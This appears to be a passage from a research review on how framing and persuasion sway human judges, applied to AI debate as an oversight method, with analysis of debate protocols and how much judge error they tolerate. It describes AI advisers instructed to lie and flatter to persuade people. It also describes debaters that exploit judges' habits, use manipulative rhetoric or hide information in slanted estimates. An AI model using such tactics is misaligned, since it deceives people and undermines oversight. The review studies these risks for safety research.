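Philosophers consider odd hypothetical cases as part of their work, and they do well on the reflection test. *One Way To Do Philosophy* cites a sample of 4,000 people in which those with philosophical training scored up to three times better than those without it. If reflection or practice with thought experiments protected people from framing, it should affect philosophers less than other people.

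*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) compared professional philosophers with academics from other fields on a version of the disease problem and variants of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes in a way that kills one. People find some ways of intervening worse than others, and their opinion of one variant can depend on which they read first. The philosophers showed substantial framing and order effects, no smaller than those of the other academics.

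Some participants had to wait before answering, and were encouraged to use the time to consider "different ways of describing the case". Neither this nor familiarity with the problems, self-reported expertise on the issues or having had a stable opinion beforehand reduced the effects. This is some evidence against the idea that a frame stops influencing people once they consider the description it leaves out. But the philosophers may not have considered other descriptions, since encouragement is weaker than the writing task in Simon and colleagues' second study, or they may have done so and still had no way to decide which description to trust.

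The result doesn't seem to be a fluke. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on Daily Nous, notes that later work has confirmed Schwitzgebel and Cushman's findings on order effects. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (2011) verified philosophers' expertise rather than relying on self-reports, and still found a link between their personality and their judgments about free will.

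However, participants in all of these studies gave verdicts on cases and were not asked to find the flaw in an argument. Philosophers spend more of their training on finding such flaws, and a debate judge needs to do the same.

### Finance executives and bank managers

Forecasts in finance, unlike judgments in moral philosophy, eventually turn out right or wrong. Berthet describes 40 quarterly surveys, from 2001 to 2011, in which senior finance executives predicted the American stock market's return over the next year and gave a range they were 80 percent sure would contain it. The actual return fell inside the range only 36.3 percent of the time, and even in the calmest quarters the figure was 59 percent. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80 percent of past returns covered 42.2 points.

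Berthet found that overconfidence was the most recurrent bias across management, finance, medicine and law. Overconfidence is different from framing, but it matters for persuasion because overconfident people give too little weight to good counterarguments.

For framing itself, he cites an experiment in which management students imagined sitting on a company's board. When the case emphasized gains, 45.5 percent of them chose the safe option, compared with 9 percent when it emphasized losses. Other students first drew a causal map, a diagram of how they thought the factors in the problem affected one another, and 36.4 percent of them chose the safe option under either wording. Senior managers at a bank showed the same pattern. Their experience hadn't removed the framing effect, but spending a few minutes drawing a causal map apparently did. The percentages would fit groups of about 22 students,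 so the exact sizes of these effects are very uncertain.

### When knowledge should help

Expertise could protect people mainly by helping them catch false claims, but most of these experiments don't test this. They use an imaginary disease or a hypothetical drug and give participants all the relevant facts. Both wordings are also true, so experts should have a smaller advantage than they would against a claim that conflicts with what they know.

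An expert can resist a persuasive argument solely because of what they already believed, without judging the argument any better than a layperson does. Suppose an argument multiplies the odds that both give its conclusion by four. A layperson who starts at 50 percent ends at 80 percent and now believes the conclusion. An expert who starts at 5 percent (odds of 1 to 19) ends at about 17 percent (odds of 4 to 19) and still thinks it unlikely.

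Prior knowledge helps experts tell sound arguments from unsound ones only as far as it is accurate. Otherwise, it just makes them harder to persuade. Rejecting an argument because its conclusion contradicts a prior belief is useful when the conclusion is false, but it also leads an expert whose belief is wrong to reject a sound argument.

Accuracy depends a good deal on feedback. A weather forecaster who gives an 80 percent chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and over hundreds of forecasts can learn how often it rains when they say 80 percent. A judge who sets damages never learns the correct amount, because there isn't one to look up, and a philosopher gets no answer to the trolley problem. The finance executives did learn the actual returns, but that could correct their confidence only if they compared each return with the range they had given, and they had just one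 yearly return to compare each year.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from an outcome. Berthet describes a study in which 37 physicians read eight cases and listed the biases they saw in the reasoning. They found an average of 3.45 biases when the outcome implied a wrong diagnosis and 1.75 when it implied a correct one. The outcome seems to have influenced how they judged the reasoning.

There is little evidence that familiar formats also help experts, although an expert should be able to recognize a standard description and recall what it usually omits. Familiarity may make a format easier to read without making readers more suspicious of it. Magistrate judges routinely see settlement offers, which might explain why framing affected them somewhat less than laypeople, but the doctors in the mail survey were no better than patients at interpreting a reduction "by a third".

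### How knowledge could hurt

Experts have more material for defending a first impression. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found a hint of this in an earlier experiment, in 2012. The order in which philosophers read moral cases influenced both their verdicts and the general principles they endorsed afterwards. The philosophers seem to have adjusted their principles to fit their verdicts, although principles ought to help correct verdicts that depend on something as arbitrary as order.

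Judges can become attached to their own earlier decisions. In another experiment that Berthet describes, they were more likely to convict a defendant if they, rather than a colleague, had ordered the detention. Legal knowledge doesn't obviously prevent this, and might make the conviction easier to justify.

Experience also gives people answers they can reuse. Berthet cites an experiment in which hospital residents reviewed six cases and then diagnosed eight new ones as fast as they could. Second-year residents were less accurate on new cases that resembled the earlier ones, because they tended to reuse the earlier diagnosis. An AI debater could exploit this by making a new problem look like one the judge has seen before.

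### Knowing the subject and judging the argument

Researchers could separate subject knowledge from skill at evaluating arguments by giving physicians and judges sound and unsound arguments about both medicine and law. If subject knowledge matters, each profession should be better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones in its own field. If skill at evaluating arguments carries over between fields, as Irving and Askell hoped, people who do well in one field should also do well in the other. None of the experiments on these four professions tested this, because they mostly varied the wording, the order or an irrelevant number without changing the quality of the argument.

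They also compared averages. Berthet quotes a warning from Guthrie and his colleagues that their results "do not tell us which judges were influenced and by how much". Some of the legal judges may have ignored the $75,000 figure. Berthet argues that finding such people would take tests based on the decisions a profession actually makes, and he mentions one for doctors that uses 22 medical scenarios to measure ten biases. Some experiments with AI advisers use self-rated expertise instead, which is a poor substitute for such tests because it also captures the overconfidence that makes expertise risky.

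In AI debate, a judge's expertise is probably most useful on narrow factual points that the judge can check from memory. It is less useful for the overall verdict, where the judge's starting beliefs are less likely to be accurate.

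## Who is swayed by AI advisers and AI debaters

Most of the experiments so far used fixed texts. An AI system can reply to objections and try another argument, so a trait that helps someone recognize a misleading paragraph might not help in a misleading conversation. Researchers have recently begun to test how people respond to AI persuaders, and one team also measured participants' need for cognition.

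### Advisers that argue for wrong answers

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One question was which way a helium balloon moves in a car that is accelerating forwards (it moves forwards too). Students in the first experiment got 49 percent of the questions right, about what guessing would give.

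Each person then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model that was told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. For some people it argued for the correct answer in all of the first four conversations, and for others in none of them. The first two experiments also included an adviser that was right half the time. In the fifth conversation the adviser always disagreed with the person. The table shows persuader success in that conversation, which is the share of people who ended up choosing the adviser's answer.

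| Experiment | Last question | Feedback after each answer | Adviser always right before | Adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | One the student had got right with high confidence | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | One the student had got right with high confidence | No | 38% | 48% |

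Students who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to rely less on a bad adviser. Without that feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38 and 48 percent is within the range of chance. The rows without feedback are the closest to AI debate, where judges wouldn't learn the correct answers either.

In the third experiment, the adviser always used the last conversation to try to talk a student out of a correct answer, and it succeeded 42 percent of the time overall. With other students, the adviser stated the wrong answer without arguing for it and succeeded 17 percent of the time, so most of its influence came from the conversation.

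The fourth experiment used adults recruited online, and the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. Persuader success across all conversations was 83 percent for GPT-5 and 65 percent for the human advisers.

Distrust didn't reliably stop people from following advice. In the first experiment, students rated the adviser that had always been wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, although 61 percent of them had just accepted its answer. They also thought the adviser was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been told to mislead them.

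### Need for cognition against an adviser

After the conversations in the first three experiments, students filled in a 30-item version of StP-II, the susceptibility questionnaire that includes need for cognition. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the adviser disagreed with the student and found that persuader success was 3.9 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in need for cognition.

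The evidence for this link is fairly good but not overwhelming. The *p*-value was 0.005, but correcting for the ten subscales raises it to 0.054. Need for cognition also predicted how far students' confidence moved towards the adviser's answer, by 3.6 points per standard deviation, and that result remained significant after the correction (*p* = 0.009). None of the other nine subscales had a significant link after correction.

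But the effect is small. Someone two standard deviations above average would be about 8 points less likely than an average person to accept the adviser's answer. Feedback in the third experiment cut the success of the consistently wrong adviser by 27 points.

Part of the link could come from the wording of the questionnaire. It measured need for cognition with three statements, such as "Learning new ways to think doesn't excite me very much", and agreeing with any of them lowers the score. People who tend to agree with whatever they read would score low on need for cognition and might also go along with an adviser, even if the trait itself had no effect. The usual 18-item scale guards against this by reversing half of its statements.

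A bigger problem for choosing judges is that the 3.9 points cover both advisers who argued for true answers and those who argued for false ones. The analysis adjusts for the possibility that true answers are easier to argue for, but that doesn't show whether need for cognition had a different effect in the two cases. The elaboration likelihood model predicts a difference, but if high scorers resisted true advice as much as false advice, they would be no better at judging than other people.

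### Self-rated expertise and confidence

Students also rated how much they had studied physics, logic and probability, from "none" to "advanced". Those with higher ratings were no harder to persuade (*p* = 0.40 across the three subjects). In probability they were slightly easier to persuade, but one such result among three subjects could easily be chance.

This is weak evidence about real experts. Only 3 percent of the ratings were "advanced", and by the reported coefficient, a one-unit increase in rated experience was associated with less than 2 points of extra accuracy on the original questions. Such a poor measure of knowledge can hardly be used to test whether knowledge protects people from persuasion. The result does suggest that asking candidates how much they have studied is a poor way to find people who resist persuasion.

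Confidence in the original answer was a better predictor, but its effect depended on whether that answer was right. Jones and colleagues fitted a model to conversations in which the adviser's past accuracy did not indicate whether its current advice was right.

| Student's first answer | Persuader success at 50% confidence | Persuader success at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, so the adviser argued for a false answer | 82% | 60% |
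| Wrong, so the adviser argued for a true answer | 83% | 77% |

When students were 50 percent confident, the adviser did equally well with true and false answers, but when they were 90 percent confident, it did 17 points better with true ones. This gap did not depend on the few conversations in which the adviser gave up on a false answer. The most likely reason for it is that people who are confidently right often know why, and can check the adviser's argument against what they know, while people who are confidently wrong have less to check it against.

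People can't tell for themselves which row they are in. Students were wrong on 45 percent of the answers they gave with at least 90 percent confidence. A judge facing an unfamiliar question in an AI debate will usually be less confident than those students were.

When the adviser flattered the person in its first message, its odds of success were about 2.5 times as high, allowing for how the person had opened the conversation. Flattery wasn't randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the success. It also can't be the main source of an AI adviser's influence, since GPT-5 persuaded most people while flattering them in only 8 percent of conversations, compared with 40 percent for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

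### Rhetoric in detective debates

Unlike an AI adviser, an AI debater has an opponent who can point out its bad arguments. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is enough to neutralize manipulative rhetoric. In the study, 369 people each judged one debate about a detective story, in which one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used one of four kinds of manipulation: anchoring, verbosity, logical fallacies or jargon.

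The manipulations moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 percent interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is half the gap between the 67 percent of judges who sided with the first speaker when that speaker used the manipulation and the 50 percent who did when the second speaker used it. The estimates for the four kinds ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was significant by itself, and the experiment was too small to show which kind works best.

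The 8.6 points may overstate the usual effect of such rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges. But nobody had trained these debaters to win, and they didn't adapt to the person judging them, so a debater trained against human judges could well do better.

Judges rated their experience of judging and taking part in debates, and their familiarity with detective stories and with biases and rhetoric. None of these ratings was associated with better verdicts or with consistent resistance to the manipulation. Judges who knew detective stories well were right less often than those who didn't (42 versus 58 percent), but the difference was only just statistically significant and was one of several comparisons.

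The result for familiarity with bias is less precise than it looks. Each extra point of familiarity multiplied the odds of siding with the manipulator by 1.00, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.14. Over the six steps from the bottom to the top of the seven-point scale, that interval widens to between 0.43 and 2.2. A person who knows a great deal about rhetoric could therefore be much harder or much easier to manipulate than a person who knows nothing about it.

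Across all the debates, judges named the culprit about 52 percent of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. When almost nobody can tell who is right, differences in accuracy between judges are mostly luck, so there was also little for any trait to explain.

### Whether the first speaker has an advantage

Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful debater spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a preference for the first speaker, which would fit the order effects persuasion researchers have found with ordinary messages.

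But the experiment used only four stories, and the truthful debater always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. Among judges who explained their verdicts, 72 and 66 percent were right about the first pair, and 51 and 29 percent about the second. Differences in difficulty between the stories could therefore account for the whole effect. The six AI judges found the first pair slightly harder when nobody used a manipulation, which favours a real order effect, but people and language models may not find the same stories hard. Running each debate in both orders would show whether speaking order matters.

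### Noticing the manipulation

After giving a verdict, judges said whether they had noticed biased reasoning and which side had used more of it. Of the 297 judges who had read a manipulated debate, 88 (30 percent) correctly named the manipulator. Of those 88, 48 percent had voted for the manipulator, compared with 63 percent of the others.

This could mean that people who recognize a manipulation discount it. But the question came after the verdict, so the verdict could also have influenced the answer. Someone who has just voted against a debater has a reason to call that debater biased. Judges generally weren't good at detecting manipulation, since 55 percent reported some bias in manipulated debates and 49 percent reported it in debates without manipulation.

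Even if noticing the manipulation reduced the manipulator's influence, it didn't make verdicts more accurate. Judges who correctly identified the manipulator were right about the culprit 52 percent of the time, and the others 51 percent. This isn't surprising, because the truthful debater was the manipulator in half of the manipulated debates. A judge who marks down a debater for using jargon will therefore reject some true accusations along with the false ones.

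The reasons people gave for their verdicts were more closely related to accuracy. Judges who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, and the rest 46 percent. Most of this difference came from one story, about a stolen necklace, in which marks on a carpet pointed to the culprit. In that story, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. In another story, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Relying on physical evidence also did not protect judges from manipulation, since 69 percent of those who did so sided with the manipulator when there was one.

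### Changing a wrong answer and keeping a right one

Neither of these studies shows whether debate makes people more accurate than they were beforehand. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared people's answers before and after in five experiments with 507 participants in total. Participants chose between a true and a false statement on a scientific or technical subject, such as quantum computers or images of black holes, then read the arguments of one or two AI systems and chose again.

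Among 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (*p* = 0.028). Among 80 people who questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for an assigned answer, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. However, the debate group started unusually low, and its final 57.6 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it isn't clearly better than guessing or than the adviser group's 48.8 percent.

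In an earlier study with more data per person, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges to assess factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones. Across 448 debates, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent. With a single adviser, it went from 61.4 to 60.0 percent.

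Both teams published enough detail to work out how often people changed a wrong answer and how often they abandoned a right one.

| Study and format | Of those who started wrong, share who ended right | Of those who started right, share who ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 11% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 41% | 44% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% | 15% |
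| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 46% | 31% |

The single adviser corrected at least as many wrong answers as the debate did, but it also led far more people to abandon right ones. In the first study, the adviser was as likely to move people away from the right answer as towards it. Debate therefore seems to help mainly by keeping people from abandoning correct answers, presumably because one of the debaters defends them. Carro and colleagues' figures are based on small numbers (19 of 54 people and 4 of 38 in the debate row), but the larger study shows the same pattern.

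With a single adviser, people have to find the flaws in a bad argument themselves, and a liking for hard thinking (need for cognition) may help. In a debate, the opponent points out some of the flaws, so the effect of need for cognition could be smaller than 3.9 points per standard deviation. It could also be larger if only people who enjoy thinking follow the exchange closely enough to benefit. No experiment has compared the effect in the two settings.

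### Prior beliefs

Rahman and colleagues stress that debate's advantage over a single adviser was greater for judges with mainstream beliefs (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points). This gap arose because the single adviser made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics slightly more accurate. Debate helped both groups about equally, raising accuracy from 64.2 to 71.1 percent among mainstream judges and from 62.0 to 69.0 percent among sceptics.

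The sceptics' general views differed from the other group's, but they started only 2 points behind on the specific claims. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether debate can correct a judge whose beliefs favour the wrong answer.

Carro and colleagues ran a more recent and harder test. They sorted people by a general belief about the topic, such as whether anyone has built a working quantum computer. People with a false general belief went from 20 percent correct on the specific question before the debate to 44 percent after it, while those with a true one went from 62 to 70 percent. Neither change was statistically significant, and each group had fewer than 50 people. If the figures are about right, debate corrected many people with false beliefs but still left most of that group with the wrong answer.

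In another experiment, people read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58 percent of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. Before reading the debate, they had been right 51 percent of the time on the first question. The higher score is consistent with the debate correcting people's general understanding of the topic.

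### Voting and confident judges

Using several judges is one way to deal with differences between them. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three after the fact and counted their votes. With a simple majority, group accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, the best result of any format they tried with people.

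Much of this gain follows mathematically from taking a majority vote. Debate raised the accuracy of the individuals in these groups by 13 points, as 20 percent changed from wrong to right and 7 percent from right to wrong. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if three independent judges each improve from 47 to 60 percent accuracy, their majority improves from 45.5 to 64.8 percent, a gain of 19 points. The extra 6 points come partly from the lower starting accuracy of the majority, which is 45.5 percent rather than 47. Weighting votes by confidence added very little, getting 47 of the 72 groups right compared with 45 for a simple majority.

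In a separate experiment, people read a debate, answered, and then discussed it in small groups for a few minutes. The discussion did not measurably improve their accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before and 62.2 percent after.

Weighting votes by confidence works only if confident judges are right more often, and the findings on this are mixed. Carro and colleagues found that accuracy was 61 percent among all judges and 74 percent among those who were at least 75 percent confident after the debate. In the detective debates, judges who gave either of the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time, and more confident judges sided with the manipulator slightly more often. Rahman and colleagues found that judges were overconfident after debates, especially when more than 80 percent sure, but less overconfident than after talking to a single adviser.

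The difference probably comes from the questions. When people could learn something from the debate, those who did had reason to be confident. Almost no one could find the culprit in the detective stories, so confidence could hardly reflect accuracy, though skilled rhetoric could still raise it. A supervisor who doesn't know the answers can't easily tell which situation applies.

### Traits nobody has tested in debates

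Neither Liu and colleagues' questionnaire nor the procedure Carro and colleagues describe includes a test of cognitive reflection, numeracy or need for cognition. The COVID-19 judges gave an AI literacy score, which doesn't measure any of the four traits. The only result on need for cognition comes from people facing a single adviser, and the evidence on domain expertise comes from self-ratings.

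Experiments of this size would be too small to show who is swayed more, even with a short trait test added. Suppose the detective study had split its 297 judges of manipulated debates by reflection score, and the manipulations had moved low scorers by 13 points and high scorers by 4. The difference of about 9 points would have a standard error of about 6, so the study would fail to detect it roughly two times in three. Detecting it reliably would take more than 1,000 judges giving one verdict each.

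Having many verdicts from each judge would help identify good judges. The COVID-19 judges assessed only about nine debates each. A judge who is right 70 percent of the time in the long run could easily get between four and nine of them right, so a score based on nine debates would mostly reflect luck. It could contribute to an average over many judges, but it couldn't show which judges were good.

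Some relevant data may already exist. Several of the 30 questions that Jones and colleagues used have a tempting wrong answer, including the Monty Hall problem and a version of the lily pad problem from Frederick's original reflection test. In this version, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. Asked when the jar was half full, people are tempted to say day 5, but the right answer is day 9. The data are public, so researchers could check whether students who did well on the questions they didn't discuss were harder to talk out of a right answer and easier to talk out of a wrong one.

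## What debate theory requires of a judge's verdicts

The judges in the detective-story and COVID-19 experiments read whole debates and then chose a side. In recent debate theory, two AI systems split a hard question into smaller ones and follow one branch of the argument, and a human judge answers only the leaf question at the end of that branch. The judge's susceptibility matters only insofar as it affects the chance that they answer that question wrongly.

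### Prover-estimator debate

In earlier protocols of this kind, one debater split a claim into subclaims and the other chose one to attack. In 2020, Beth Barnes described how a liar could win such a debate. Suppose the liar claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two primes. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find the factors. The liar splits the numbers up to the large number's square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, but neither debater knows which, so the opponent can only guess where to attack. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

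In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025, revised July 2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues designed a protocol in which one AI system, the prover, makes an argument and another, the estimator, says how likely each part of it is to be true. If the argument is flawed, nobody has to find the flaw.

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is.
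2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the answers to the subclaims.
4. If these new probabilities imply a different probability for the claim than Bob gave before, Alice gains if she predicted the direction of the difference and loses if she predicted the opposite.
5. Alice picks one subclaim to pursue, and steps 2 to 5 repeat with that subclaim as the new claim.
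6. When the claim is small enough, a person answers it. Alice gains if Bob's probability was wrong in the direction she predicted.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In the prime number example, Bob can give each of the ten claims a 10 percent chance of being false. Alice doesn't know which one is false either, so the one she picks is probably true and Bob is off by only 10 points. If she splits that claim into ten more, he is off by about 1 point. Bob therefore loses very little, even though he never finds the factor.

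Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this protocol is complete, meaning that an honest Alice can secure a minimum average reward whatever Bob does. They also prove that it is sound, meaning that a Bob with somewhat more computing power than Alice can keep her average reward low if she often gives wrong answers. Completeness depends on the kind of argument Alice has available.

### Rho-stability

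If slight doubts about many subclaims were enough to overturn the main claim, a dishonest Bob could deny a true claim while being only slightly wrong about each subclaim, and Alice would gain little by exposing him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out with a condition called rho-stability.

Take a claim, its subclaims and their correct answers. Now suppose that some of the answers go wrong at random, and that each one, considered by itself, is wrong with probability at most ε. The errors can be related to one another in any way. The decomposition is ρ-stable at that claim if, for every ε above zero,

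probability that the conclusion flips ≤ *ρ* × ε

The paper's example is the claim that a majority of studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. If 40 of 60 studies are supportive, ten of the 40 have to fail before the majority disappears. If someone picks the ten that fail at random, each supportive study fails with probability 1/4 and the majority always disappears, so *ρ* must be at least 4. No other pattern of errors makes the majority more likely to disappear for the same ε, so *ρ* is exactly 4.

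The value of *ρ* depends on both the evidence and the rule for combining it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers a majority of 50 papers out of 99. One failure would overturn this majority, and *ρ* is 50. If a conclusion needs all *n* of its subclaims to be true, *ρ* is *n*.

Three researchers who joined the paper for the July 2026 revision found and fixed an error in its definition of stability that had affected the main theorem. The earlier definition used conditional probabilities, the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to others. The corrected definition limits how often each sub-answer, considered on its own, is wrong.

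Stability is a property of the decomposition, not of the judge. A 50-to-49 majority is more fragile than a two-thirds majority, however easily the judge is swayed. Only completeness requires stability. If every argument Alice could give for a true claim is unstable, Bob can defeat whichever one she gives by assigning low probabilities, and the debate fails to establish the claim. But Alice can't use an unstable argument to make lying a winning strategy, so instability doesn't lead the debate to accept a false claim.

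Nobody knows how many questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain that such arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. They ask whether a person given three pieces of evidence could tell if the pieces were independent. In a comment on their post, Barnes pointed out that the stability condition excludes arguments in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that depends on every step. The revised definition is slightly looser and allows a ten-step proof with a *ρ* of 10, but a *ρ* that high makes the debate very sensitive to human error.

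### How much leaf error the guarantee can absorb

These proofs treat the person as an oracle, whose answers are correct by definition. Being swayed by a frame or an argument can therefore appear in the theory only as leaf error, the chance that the person answers the leaf question wrongly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't say how much leaf error their protocol can tolerate, but their proof of completeness allows a simple calculation.

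The rewards grow as the debate goes on. Let *d* be the depth, the number of times Alice splits a claim before reaching a leaf question. Her reward for the first step is at most 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1). The first check on Bob's consistency has a weight of 1/*ρ*^*d*. Each later reward has *ρ* times the weight of the one before, up to a weight of 1 for the leaf question.

In the 60-study example, *ρ* is 4. If each study is a leaf question, *d* is 1. The table shows what an honest Alice earns on average when people make no mistakes.

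| Bob's strategy | First step | Consistency check | Leaf question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth throughout | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 1/16 |
| Denies the majority, then tells the truth about the studies | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Denies the majority and casts doubt on the supportive studies | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In the last row, Bob's probabilities imply that ten of the 40 supportive studies always fail, which is consistent with his denial. Each of the 40 then has a 75 percent chance of being sound. Alice can pursue any one of them, and when a person confirms that it is sound, Bob is off by 25 points. He does best by telling the truth, and Alice then gets 1/16. In general, she always gets at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1).

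Now suppose that the person answers the leaf question wrongly with probability *δ*. Say that the leaf claim is true, Bob gave it probability *p*, and Alice said this was too low. She gains 1 − *p* if the person answers correctly and loses *p* if they don't. The difference is 1 whatever *p* is, so leaf error costs her *δ* on average:

honest Alice's average reward ≥ 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) − *δ*

Leaf error below 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) therefore keeps the guarantee positive.

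| Decomposition at every level | *ρ* | Limit on leaf error, depth 1 | Limit on leaf error, depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, all 60 of 60 in favour | 2 | 25% | 6.3% |
| Majority, 40 of 60 in favour | 4 | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| Ten steps, all necessary | 10 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Majority, 50 of 99 in favour | 50 | 0.04% | 0.00002% |

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. If Bob tells the truth throughout, Alice can say at the leaf that his probability is about right, and then a wrong human answer doesn't reduce what she earns. If he flatly denies a true claim, she earns at least 1/*ρ*^*d* before accounting for any leaf error, as in the last two rows of the first table, so at depth 1 with *ρ* = 4 she could tolerate an error rate of nearly 25 percent.

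But a positive reward for honesty isn't enough if lying earns a larger one. A dishonest Alice can earn up to *δ* by steering towards leaf questions that people get wrong. For honesty to earn more than constant lying, *δ* has to be below about half the limits in the table, or roughly 3 percent at depth 1 and 0.2 percent at depth 3 when *ρ* is 4.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what developers would need to show before relying on debate to keep an AI system honest. It lists as an open problem how low systematic human error must be. The figures above give a rough answer for one protocol, if its decompositions are stable. The paper has no evidence of stability either, and leaves that part of its argument blank.

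It is hard to say whether real judges meet these limits. The 8.6-point shift that manipulative rhetoric caused in the detective stories was in verdicts on whole debates, so it doesn't measure leaf error. A leaf question should be much easier, and the person answering it doesn't have to read the rest of the argument. But an error rate of 0.4 percent is one mistake in 256 answers, and people err more often than that on many simple tasks.

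Taking the majority answer from several people reduces random mistakes. But when a misleading wording fools most people, Condorcet's jury theorem implies that the majority is more likely to be wrong than a single person. Buhl and colleagues likewise expect random errors to cancel out during training and worry only about systematic ones.

### A newer protocol

Li and colleagues describe a different protocol for the same class of problems. Alice loses immediately if her decomposition isn't stable enough. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with higher probability for those the conclusion depends on most, and the debate continues on that subclaim. This protocol's soundness guarantee holds for each question, whereas soundness in prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions.

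The protocol has to run many times, because the chance that a single run exposes a lie may be as low as 1/*ρ*^*d*. With a *ρ* of 4 and a depth of 3, that is 1 in 64, and it takes 191 runs to catch a liar with 95 percent probability. If people independently got 1 percent of leaf questions wrong, an honest Alice would have an 85 percent chance of losing at least one of those 191 runs, so a single loss couldn't count as proof of a lie. Researchers would have to compare how often Alice loses with how often human error alone would make her lose, and these rates could be as close as 2.5 and 1 percent.

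Li and colleagues also prove that a protocol that can only ask people questions and observe their replies cannot reliably find the flaw with far fewer than *ρ*^*d* human answers. Doing better would require some knowledge of how people arrive at their answers, and Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement.

### Judges who disagree

Both protocols assume that each leaf question has one correct answer and that people give it. An earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, allows for disagreement. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of an AI system that reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to decide whether each study contains a clear methodological flaw. For each study, the system estimates what share of people would say it has one, perhaps three quarters.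 A second AI system can stop the review at any step and dispute the estimate. Human raters then answer the question, and the first system wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to its estimate.

This protocol requires the whole computation to be *K*-Lipschitz. If two groups of raters differ by at most ε in their chance of answering yes to each question, the probability of a final yes must differ by less than *K* × ε between the groups. The two groups could be the same people reading different wordings, so this condition is closer than rho-stability to the ordinary idea of susceptibility. If rewording shifts people's chance of answering yes to each question by up to 5 percentage points and *K* is 2, the final probability shifts by less than 10 points.

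However, *K* can grow in proportion to the number of steps, so small shifts can add up to a large one in a long computation. Even when *K* is 1, the proof requires the estimate to be within 1/600 of the share the raters actually give, and settling one dispute takes about 20 million human answers. Constants in such proofs are often wasteful, so these figures aren't forecasts of what a working system would need. But framing effects are usually far larger than 1/600, so the first system would have to predict how people respond to the exact wording they will see. If it did, it would win the dispute, and the framed answer would become part of the result.

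Framing can also matter when every verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater in this protocol can bias its estimates slightly without hurting its chances of winning, and use the biases to convey information unrelated to the question. The amount of information can grow with each round. They also argue that debaters can choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. Their mathematics measures the information in the transcript, not its effect on readers, so it doesn't show that anyone's beliefs would change. Still, a person could answer every leaf question correctly and come away with a slanted view of the subject.

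### Wrong answers in unknown places

The 2023 paper left open what happens if people are wrong about some questions. In 2025, Irving proposed a model in which people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and nobody knows which ones. The debater attacking a claim may choose any set of questions up to that size and change the human answers to them. The debater defending the claim can win only if the argument holds under the worst choice of errors. This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

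| Condition | Errors it allows for | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Rho-stability | Each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε | The conclusion flips with probability at most *ρ*ε |
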